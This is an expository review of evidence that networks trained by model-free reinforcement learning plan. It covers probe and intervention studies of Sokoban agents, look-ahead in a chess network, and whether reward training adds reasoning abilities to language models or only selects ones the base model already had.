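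The DRC's lead over MuZero is poor evidence that agents do better without a model. MuZero scored low even though *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that it plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. A likely reason is how it learns its model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and policies, but not future observations. Thinker also did much worse with a model of this kind. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) later gave MuZero a Thinker-style model that predicts the board itself, and it played better than in the earlier comparison.

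More search does not always help. Thinker performed about as well with nine simulated steps per move as with 19, whereas Monte Carlo tree search needed about 2,000 simulations to do well at Sokoban.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, found that search could also be reduced in newer agents that perform control tasks from images, such as pushing an object to a goal position. These agents use a learned model to score many candidate action sequences, then refine the best ones and score again. For each agent and task, they looked for a smaller search that kept success within a set tolerance. The reduced searches scored between 3.3% and 80% as many sequences as the originals. The largest drop in success was from 95% to 89%, and in several cases success rose. INTACT, an agent that also learns to propose actions directly, improved from 85% to 100% on a reaching task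 with 3.3% of its usual search.

INTACT's results suggest that a good learned policy reduces the need for search. But another agent needed 80% of its search on the same reaching task, and none of the tasks is a box-pushing puzzle full of dead ends, so Sokoban agents might not perform well with such large cuts in search.

### Separating computation from size and experience

Networks that compute for longer often also have more parameters, and they may collect different experience because they play differently. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of computation, parameter count and experience in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*.

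Ghugare and colleagues treat a policy as a program of limited length that must choose an action within a time limit. They compare two limits, t(n) and a stricter g(n), where n is the length of the state's description and g(n) becomes negligible compared with t(n)/log t(n) as n grows. They prove that, for such limits, there is a task whose optimal policy needs time of order t(n) and on which every policy limited to g(n) does arbitrarily worse. A second theorem shows that a policy with too little time can be optimal on all its training goals and still fail on infinitely many goals that take longer to reach. The theorems prove that such tasks exist, but they don't establish that Sokoban is one of them.

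The experiments used a network built around one small block, which it applies up to ten times per decision with the same weights each time. Unlike the DRC, it has no memory laid out like a board. The 31 test tasks included one in which the agent carries boxes to targets. This task is more forgiving than Sokoban because the agent picks the boxes up instead of pushing them. Another was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours and the agent has to produce a given pattern.

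The network with ten repeats solved 72.3% of its training tasks on a 4 × 5 Lights Out grid. A feedforward network with a similar number of parameters solved 1.6%, and a ResNet with about five times as many parameters solved 0.3%. On a task that involved moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, the network with ten repeats scored 99.6%, the feedforward network 34.1% and the ResNet 98.8%. The network with ten repeats also did better than the feedforward network on all the tests with more distant goals, and better than the ResNet on most of them.

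The amount of computation can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet used about twice as much as the repeated network. Reusing the same operation seems to suit these puzzles, but the choice of operation also matters, since repeating a ResNet block did not bring the same benefit as repeating a block with gates.

Ghugare and colleagues tested whether longer computation helps by producing better experience. They trained a second agent only on the moves of a first. The largest improvement came when the first agent used one repeat and the second used five. The second agent learned to play well even though the first played badly, so most of the benefit came from the second agent's own computation rather than from better experience.

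### Could learned heuristics explain the results?

The main objection to all this evidence, which Bush and colleagues raise about the DRC, is that a network could behave this way by using complex learned heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target. A network with enough good rules might solve Sokoban levels without forming a course of action and predicting its consequences.

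Rules about local patterns could produce all the proposed signs of planning. They would work on new levels and with extra boxes. The DRC uses the same weights at every square, so a rule it learned in one place would apply everywhere, and it could learn from relatively few levels. Extra thinking time could also improve the network's moves even if it never compared alternatives. Information in the DRC travels mainly between neighbouring squares, so working out which squares the player can reach, for example, may take many rounds.

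The controls rule out simpler explanations. Success on unseen levels excludes memorised solutions. Replacing circles with waiting steps shows that the circling isn't needed, and the experiment with two agents shows that better experience is not the main reason for the improvement, at least on the box tasks. The delayed first push is probably the most telling result, because it shows that extra computation can stop the network from taking an early reward that would ruin the level. But a rule applied over several rounds of computation might do the same. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. If the DRC searches, it probably does so differently from A*.

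Chung, Niekum and Krueger tried to predict an agent's next five moves from its internal computations. For MuZero, access to its plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Access to hidden activity helped only moderately, both for the DRC and for a model-free network that they classed as non-planning. The hidden activity might contain a plan or just a convenient summary of the board, and these predictions can't distinguish the two. Interventions on the DRC's memory, such as those by Bush and colleagues, are a better test.

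## What is found inside a network that learned Sokoban without a model

If a network plans, researchers should be able to read the plan before the network carries it out, and changing the plan should change what the network does. Bush and colleagues tested both predictions on a DRC with three layers and three rounds of computation per move. After training on reward alone for 250 million moves, the network solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Like earlier DRCs, it solved more of the harder levels when it had extra time before its first move.

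### What a plan might look like in the network's memory

In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on the squares next to it, and the DRC's memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They looked for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
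- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the network does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled every earlier position. If the player later pushes a box two squares to the right and then one square up, the first two squares on the box's route get the label "right" and the third gets "up". Together, the labels map where the player and the boxes will go.

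### Reading the arrows with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept's value from a network's internal activity. Each layer of this DRC stores 32 numbers per square in the part of its memory that Bush and colleagues examined. For each of the concept's five possible values, the smallest probe multiplies these numbers by 32 learned weights and adds up the results. It then picks the value with the highest total. This probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute much about Sokoban on its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, from levels not used to train the probes.

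Accuracy would be a misleading score here. No box will be pushed again on about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be about 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). For the value "left", P is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left". The macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five values, so "never" counts for only a fifth of it.

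They also trained baseline probes on the raw board. Without this comparison, a high score might only mean that the answer is easy to guess from the position. These are the scores, averaged over the five values, with the range across the network's three layers:

| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
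| Network's memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is what is on that square. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer test, and it still does far worse than a probe that reads the network's memory for a single square. Adding more squares to the input helps the baseline much more than it helps the memory probes, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square's position in its memory.

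The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of timed moves, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes with access to a whole layer of memory, and 64 times as many weights, predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than the baseline. So the network seems to store a map of routes rather than a numbered list of moves.

### How the routes form

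Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the arrows after every round of computation and see how they changed. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met. Several routes often grew in the same round. Standard search algorithms extend one position at a time, whereas the DRC updates every square at once.

The network also dropped bad routes. On one board, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to a target. The player could not have got behind the box to push it round the corner, and the box would have blocked the way to another box and target. Within a few more rounds, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. On other boards, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of the boxes to a different target.

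When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the network found another way round. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, sometimes keeping to the longer route. It also produced routes between boxes and targets on boards with no player, though on some of these boards the routes later disappeared.

These examples come from boards the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. Bush and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on ordinary levels. They held the player still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 rounds of computation. The arrows matched the network's later behaviour better as the rounds went on.

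### A board with a long corridor

One board shows the process particularly well. It has a corridor with a single entrance, a box and its target at the far end, and another target on the entrance square. A second box sits next to the entrance, and the player starts beside it. Pushing this box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but makes the level impossible to solve, because the player can no longer get into the corridor.

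After three rounds of computation, the arrows show the player stepping up into the nearby box and pushing it onto the entrance target. If the network has to move now, it does this and fails. If the researchers hold the player still, a path grows from the far end of the corridor toward the entrance, a few squares at a time. When it reaches the entrance, the arrows near the player change to show the player pushing the nearby box to the right, out of the way, and walking in. When the player is held still for five extra steps, the network solves the level.

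If the network needs the path to reach the entrance, longer corridors should take more time. Bush and colleagues tested this on 80 boards for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the boards, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

### Writing a different plan into the network

To check whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each value of a concept has its own list of 32 weights in the probe, w, and adding this list to the 32 numbers stored for a square, g, should make the network represent that value there:

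g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which a box could go to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short option. In the network's internal representation, the researchers marked the squares of the short option "never" and put a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the whole level using the long option.

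As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar overall size:

| Layer changed | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sent the player the long way surprisingly often. Their success rate varied from one random list to another with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some lists probably happened to make the short path unattractive. The probe weights worked much more consistently, and they also changed squares the researchers had not edited. When Bush and colleagues read the arrows again after four moves, the network had filled in the rest of the long route.

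The most convincing intervention used 200 boards with a blockable corridor, none of which the network could solve without extra time. In one version, the researchers wrote a single arrow on the entrance square, showing the player walking into the corridor. The same arrow would have appeared there if the path from the far end had reached that square. When the researchers chose the right layer and strength, the network solved many of these levels without the extra time. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product, because supplying an intermediate result of the computation was enough to produce the final one.

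### When the arrows appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many extra medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five steps to compute. The probes' performance and the number of extra levels solved rose together, and the network benefited reliably from extra time only once the arrows were well developed.

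One would expect this correlation if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan. But it is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training and any two of them would be correlated.

### The circuit that draws the routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a different DRC of the same size to find out how it constructs its routes. The two papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so the work is not wholly independent, but the network was trained separately and the method is different.

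Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 carry parts of a route, which they called path channels. A strong value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right, and this value can be read without a probe.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. Having both solves a problem that maps of arrows have when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to the short-term channel.

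The network builds a route in four steps:

1. **Starting:** weights that respond to boxes and targets put the first arrows next to them.
2. **Extending:** small sets of weights, the plan extension kernels, copy an arrow to the next square along. Some work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
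3. **Pruning:** walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. **Choosing:** where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing the information these channels carried from one move to the next, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The network solved 57.6% fewer medium levels. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way reduced the number solved by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

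To test pruning separately, the researchers found places where a route had just collapsed next to a negative value and made that value positive. This preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. On one board, the network then planned to push a box through a wall.

The circuit also explains why a DRC failed on zigzag corridors more than 15 squares wide. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and the network had only needed routes that fit on a small board. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Larger factors could make the routes unstable.

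Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. In the one network whose training they followed, the mutual suppression between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

Their account doesn't explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan.

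### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on a DRC with one layer and nine rounds per move, and another with nine layers and one round per move. Both networks had readable arrows that improved with extra time, and changing the arrows changed the networks' behaviour. The second network is more informative because it has no extra rounds of computation between moves, which makes it close to an ordinary network with memory.

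They also examined a ResNet, which has no memory. Its arrows for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and its arrows for the player up to about the sixteenth. It therefore seems to refine a plan from block to block within a single pass. This may be why the ResNet in the previous section did so well on ordinary levels.

The results are much less clear for Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Bush and colleagues found little sign of the player's path to the end of the episode when they probed the network. Probes for only the next 16 moves did better, but the researchers call these findings very preliminary and report no interventions. Planning to the end of a level makes less sense when ghosts keep moving, so they may have probed for the wrong concept.

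In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reported a more unusual check of the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the earlier findings and disabled web access. On average, the agents' reports recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings, with better results on probing than on interventions. The reports did not recover the search from both ends. The check adds only a little support because it involved no new game, Chung is an author of both papers, and the language models behind the agents may have been trained on the 2025 paper.

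### Look-ahead in a chess network that learned from search

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which proposes a move without searching. They used puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. In each test, they replaced the network's activity at a single square with activity from another board position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a later move in the line would land on that square.

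This resembles the Sokoban result, but Leela's training was not model-free in the sense used here. Its network learned to predict the moves preferred by a tree search, which used the rules of chess to look ahead. The Leela result shows that a network can learn look-ahead from a planner, whereas the DRC had no planner to copy.

The evidence on Leela is also more limited in that Jenner and colleagues tested a single line of play and did not examine whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

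A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where Leela "forgets" the right answer, and attributes the failure to learned priors that override look-ahead. An experimenter who found look-ahead inside Leela could therefore still be wrong about which move it would play.

### Objections to the evidence

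A standard objection to probes is that they can pick up information that predicts behaviour without causing it. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this happened to some extent in Sokoban, where the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. To compare editing the path channels with editing through a probe, they used each method to try to change the network's next action. For the player's movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing with a probe worked 20.7% of the time. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes were thus an imperfect guide to the player's path but a good guide to the boxes' paths. The ablations of the path channels don't depend on probes.

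A second objection is that the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, which makes it very easy to represent routes on a grid. Bush and colleagues accept that their network was particularly well suited to this task, and that nobody has yet shown that a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The tests with a ResNet and with Mini PacMan don't settle this, because the ResNet also keeps the layout of the board and Mini PacMan is also played on a grid.

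The objection limits how far the finding generalises, but the layout alone doesn't explain the finding. The layout gives the network somewhere to write arrows, and training on reward produced the weights that write them, start routes from both ends and erase a route that hits a wall.

Richens and colleagues, who proved that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices alone, warn that using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The experimenter needs a theory of how the agent uses an internal state in order to predict what changing that state should do. If the theory is that the agent consults a model, the experimenter has assumed part of what the experiment was meant to prove.

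This worry is partly justified. If the player avoids a path after "never" is written on it, the result fits the theory that the network plans, but it also fits a network that simply avoids squares with that mark. However, a prediction that assumes a theory can still fail, as happened when the idea of a timetable of moves was tested. The corridor experiment also tested a much more specific prediction, that one arrow at the entrance would replace several steps of computation. The study of the circuit reduces the worry further, because it starts from the weights and describes how they turn a board into a route.

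The theorem can't take the place of these experiments, because it doesn't cover Sokoban's irreversible moves or agents with a single goal.

### Does the network plan?

The evidence is strongest for two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set. The network forms plans, in that its memory contains connected routes for moves it has not yet made. Interventions and ablations show that these plans also influence its actions. The map of arrows captures some of the order that a plan requires, because each route has its own order and the long-term and short-term channels separate pushes that happen at different times. How the network orders the boxes remains unclear.

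The remaining condition, that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, is harder to judge. The box arrows predict where boxes will go, not just an amount of reward. The plan extension kernels encode which square a move leads to, and the negative values encode that a wall stops it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. By the definition used here, it is an implicit and partial world model.

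The network's way of evaluating routes is fairly crude. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly built routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer one, although every move reduces its reward. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network tends to take whichever route connects first, rather than adding up the penalties along each route and comparing the totals. The first to connect is usually the shortest, because routes grow at a limited speed.

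The network checks whether a route works, and in some cases whether it would make the rest of the level unsolvable, but not how much reward it would bring. This meets the condition as Bush and colleagues state it, and classical planners that stop at the first workable solution do no more. Someone who thinks planning requires comparing the value of different outcomes would find the evidence insufficient.

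The DRC applies learned rules about local patterns, such as "extend the route by one square" and "erase the route behind an obstacle", and together these rules carry out a form of planning. Before the player moves, they build a route, test it against the board and replace it if it fails. Search algorithms also consist of simple rules applied many times, so relying on local rules is compatible with planning.

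## Reasoning in language models trained by model-free reinforcement

The DRC started from random weights and learned Sokoban entirely from reward. Language models also receive model-free training, but by then they have already learned a great deal from text. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first pre-train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Many developers then train the base model further on reward, after which it often writes pages of working before it answers.

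### Reward for correct answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company DeepSeek had pre-trained a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. To produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers gave this model problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, without first training it on worked examples chosen by people. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, some of which used examples.

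According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The prompt instructed the model to reason before answering, and a further reward encouraged it to put its reasoning in a marked block.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each problem. It compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

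A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25, so A is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts. This rule is close to the DRC's model-free training rule, but it uses the group's average in place of the network's own estimate of future reward.

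During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On a larger set of competition problems, the finished DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

This behaviour is puzzling for a reward maximiser. The model gets the format reward for any block of reasoning, whatever it contains, and the checker evaluates only the answer. Writing more reasoning brings no reward in itself and changes nothing outside the model, yet training on reward made the model do it.

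### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat thinking as something the agent chooses to do. They start with a standard Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards, and add a set of thought states and a set of thought actions to form a "thought Markov decision process".

At each step, the policy picks one action based on the environment state s and the thought state τ. An environment action changes only s and may earn a reward, while a thought action changes only τ and earns no reward. For a language model, τ is the reasoning written so far, and s is the question plus any part of the answer the model has already given.

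Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought has a fixed result and that the agent can reach some reward from every state. They also assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might keep thinking just to put off a penalty. The discount factor γ applies to thoughts as well as actions, so thinking delays reward and makes it worth less.

Under these assumptions, an agent following an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy has the agent think k times in some state before acting, its value in that state is γᵏ times its value after the last thought. The agent could take the same actions without thinking first and receive the same reward k steps sooner, so the policy is not optimal.

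So thinking can only help an agent that still has something to learn. To see when learning would select it, Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, in which the agent calculates the value of every action under its current policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats. The value of an environment action a is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

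A thought c that leads to thought state τ′ has the value:

q(s, τ, c) = γ v(s, τ′)

Their main theorem states that if policy iteration replaces an environment action with a thought, then v(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ). Policy iteration selects the thought only if its value, γv(s, τ′), exceeds v(s, τ), the value of the agent's previous action. Since γ is below 1, v(s, τ′) must also exceed v(s, τ). The agent must therefore already contain a better way of behaving in that situation, and the thought switches the agent to it.

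### A corridor with two rows

The paper's example is a corridor of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states, drawn as two rows. The initial policy always moves right in the top row and always left in the bottom row. A thought switches the agent between rows without moving it along the corridor. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, and that the agent is in the bottom row, four squares from the goal. Its current policy leads it away from the goal, so the policy's value there is 0. A single step to the right doesn't help, because the bottom-row policy then turns the agent back. In the top row, the agent would reach the goal on its fourth step, which is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. Switching rows first takes one more step, so it is worth 0.66. The first round of policy iteration therefore selects the thought that switches rows.

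The square next to the goal differs from the others because a step right from there earns 1 immediately. The agent learns to go right along the bottom row by working back from that square, one square per round. Once it has learned to go right from three squares away, a step right from four squares away is worth 0.73. This is more than the 0.66 for thinking, so the agent steps right without thinking first. After four rounds of Hanna and Corrado's run, the agent went straight to the goal from nearby squares but still thought first in distant ones. After ten rounds, it had stopped thinking in every square.

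Policy iteration considers every action in every state, whereas a learner that works from experience has to try a thought before it can find out that the thought helps. For tasks with a single goal and two thought states, Hanna and Corrado show that thoughts reduce an upper bound on the difficulty of learning if

p_c × p₁ > p₀

Here p₀ and p₁ are the lowest chances of reaching the goal from the first and second thought states, and p_c is the lowest chance that the untrained policy produces the thought that leads from the first to the second. If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 50%, the untrained policy has to produce that thought more than 2% of the time.

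The corridor agent eventually stops thinking, but there are reasons to doubt that a language model would. The GRPO objective has no discount, so a longer chain of reasoning doesn't reduce the reward for a correct answer. The proof also allows any policy, including one that maps each question directly to its answer. A real network can do only limited computation per token, and on hard problems it may have no good policy without intermediate text.

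### Sums and a small grid

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the theorem's condition by asking 11 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to add five four-digit numbers. In 1,000 prompts, they gave only the problem, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. Another 1,000 prompts also worked through the correct partial sums until only 20018 + 6850 remained.

The partial sums improved every model's accuracy, which ranged from 0% to 7.2% without them and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 5% to 96%.

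This confirms that the right text can put a model in a state from which it does much better. But the researchers wrote that text themselves, and so did three of the four additions for the model. They did not test whether the models would produce the partial sums unprompted, or train any of the models on reward. The result therefore supports the condition that p₁ is much larger than p₀, but does not measure p_c.

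Their second experiment does include reinforcement. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and can also output the letters A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained a network to imitate a player that repeatedly chose A or B at random, heading for the bottom right corner after A and the top left after B. The network learned to move between the two corners in the same way, outputting the matching letter before each trip.

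The researchers then trained the agent on a new task with REINFORCE, a simple model-free algorithm. The agent received a reward of 1 for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, and 0 otherwise. They compared agents with and without pre-training, and with and without the ability to output letters.

Only the pre-trained agents learned the task, and those that could output letters learned it much faster. After training, the researchers watched one of these produce A, walk to the bottom right, produce B and walk to the top left. The pre-trained agents without letters improved slowly. They seem to have found a substitute for letters, because two or three moves down in a row also tended to set off the trip to the bottom right.

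The experiment is a proof of concept, because the researchers built the useful link between letters and trips into the pre-training. But it shows that reward alone can teach an agent to give itself cues that have no effect on the world.

### Whether this is planning

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to predict consequences, which the grid agent has no obvious need to do. The letter A sets off a learned routine, and the agent can benefit from the routine without predicting where it will lead. Hanna and Corrado say that thinking, as they describe it, involves no forward prediction or search. They compare it to planning because it improves the agent's choice in its present situation before the agent acts.

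Besides using its thoughts to trigger a routine, a language model can write down a possible step, work out what follows, notice a contradiction and try something else. Guo and colleagues report that checking, reflection and changes of strategy developed during R1-Zero's training. The text then works like a spare Sokoban board, on which a player can push boxes about without spoiling the real level. If the working determines the answer, this arguably meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, at least in mathematics, where the consequences of a step can be derived on the page. Establishing that it does requires changing the working and seeing whether the answer changes too, because reading the working isn't enough. The partial sums are a very simple version of that test.

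Language models also prepare some words in advance without writing anything down. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal activity represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When they suppressed the representation of one of these words, the model wrote a line that ended with a different rhyming word. These representations resemble the planned routes inside the Sokoban network, but the finding doesn't show that training on reward produced the ability.

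The same doubt applies to R1-Zero's reasoning, because "model-free" describes only the last stage of its training. Pre-training is predictive learning on text, and much of that text describes the consequences of actions or solves problems step by step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their base model was trained on a great deal of reasoning, and that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

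They tried to rule out the second influence by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. A model therefore doesn't need to have seen other reasoning models' output to improve in this way. Qwen2-Math-7B had presumably still seen many solutions written by people, so the result can't show how much of the reasoning came from reward.

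### Whether reinforcement adds abilities or selects them

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving base models many more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

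They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems, with these results:

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 updates | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 updates | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 updates | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

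Reinforcement made the model far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the base model solved slightly more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models of up to 32 billion parameters, and on programming and visual problems. On the AIME, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four others.

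The researchers read the base model's working for the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain much of its success.

Their evidence that training doesn't expand the range of problems the model can solve is stronger than their evidence that it narrows that range. The losses in the table are small, and on an easier set of problems pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 updates, then fell to 95.4% after 450. One of the five other algorithms they tried scored slightly higher than the base model on both training and new problems.

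The way GRPO works helps explain the pattern. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight will contain no correct attempt. All eight rewards are then equal, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing its weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses concentrate on problems where the base model's correct solutions are rare. In its study of 3,000 prompts, keeping the trained model close to the base model on the risky prompts preserved those rare solutions.

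The limit doesn't seem to come from the size of the network. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement, and it solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. The same size of model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.6%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on R1's text solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. A network can therefore learn to reason better from another model's text than from its own trial and error. Yue and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is exploration, since there are so many possible texts that a model rarely finds a good one that its pre-training made improbable.

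Better exploration might therefore change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would do the same.

Other critics point to combinations of skills. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), two groups found in 2025 that reinforcement may teach models to combine skills from pre-training, though it remains unclear whether models can learn completely new skills. The grid agent shows how hard it is to tell a new ability from an existing one. Nobody had trained it to visit both corners in order, so the task was new. But it already wandered between those corners and would sometimes have succeeded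 by chance, so pass@k would count the task as something it could already do.

On long problems, making existing skills more reliable can be hard to distinguish from adding new ones, though the title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents the two as alternatives. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, and reinforcement raises this to 99%. On a problem with 40 steps, its chance of success rises from 1.5% to 67%, and a few hundred samples from the base model would show that it could already solve the problem. With 200 steps, the chance rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. Reinforcement has improved each step by the same amount in both cases, but no practical number of samples would show the base model solving the longer problem.

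## Classical conditioning: what an animal learns when one event predicts another

A language model learns so much in pre-training that it is hard to tell what it later learned from reward. Psychologists who work with animals can start with a tone or a light that means nothing to the animal and control what follows it. In classical conditioning, they arrange for one event to predict another, regardless of what the animal does.

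*The Basic Findings In Classical Conditioning* recounts how Ivan Pavlov discovered classical conditioning during the research on digestion that won him the 1904 Nobel Prize. In a typical experiment, a dog hears a metronome and then gets food. The food makes the dog salivate without any training. After enough pairings, the dog salivates when it hears the metronome alone.

The simplest explanation is that the pairings gave the dog a connection from the metronome to salivation, similar to the reflex connection it already had from food to salivation. This would be a stimulus-response association, and the metronome need not make the dog think of food. Alternatively, the dog may have learned a stimulus-stimulus association, in which the metronome activates a representation of food and that representation makes the dog salivate.

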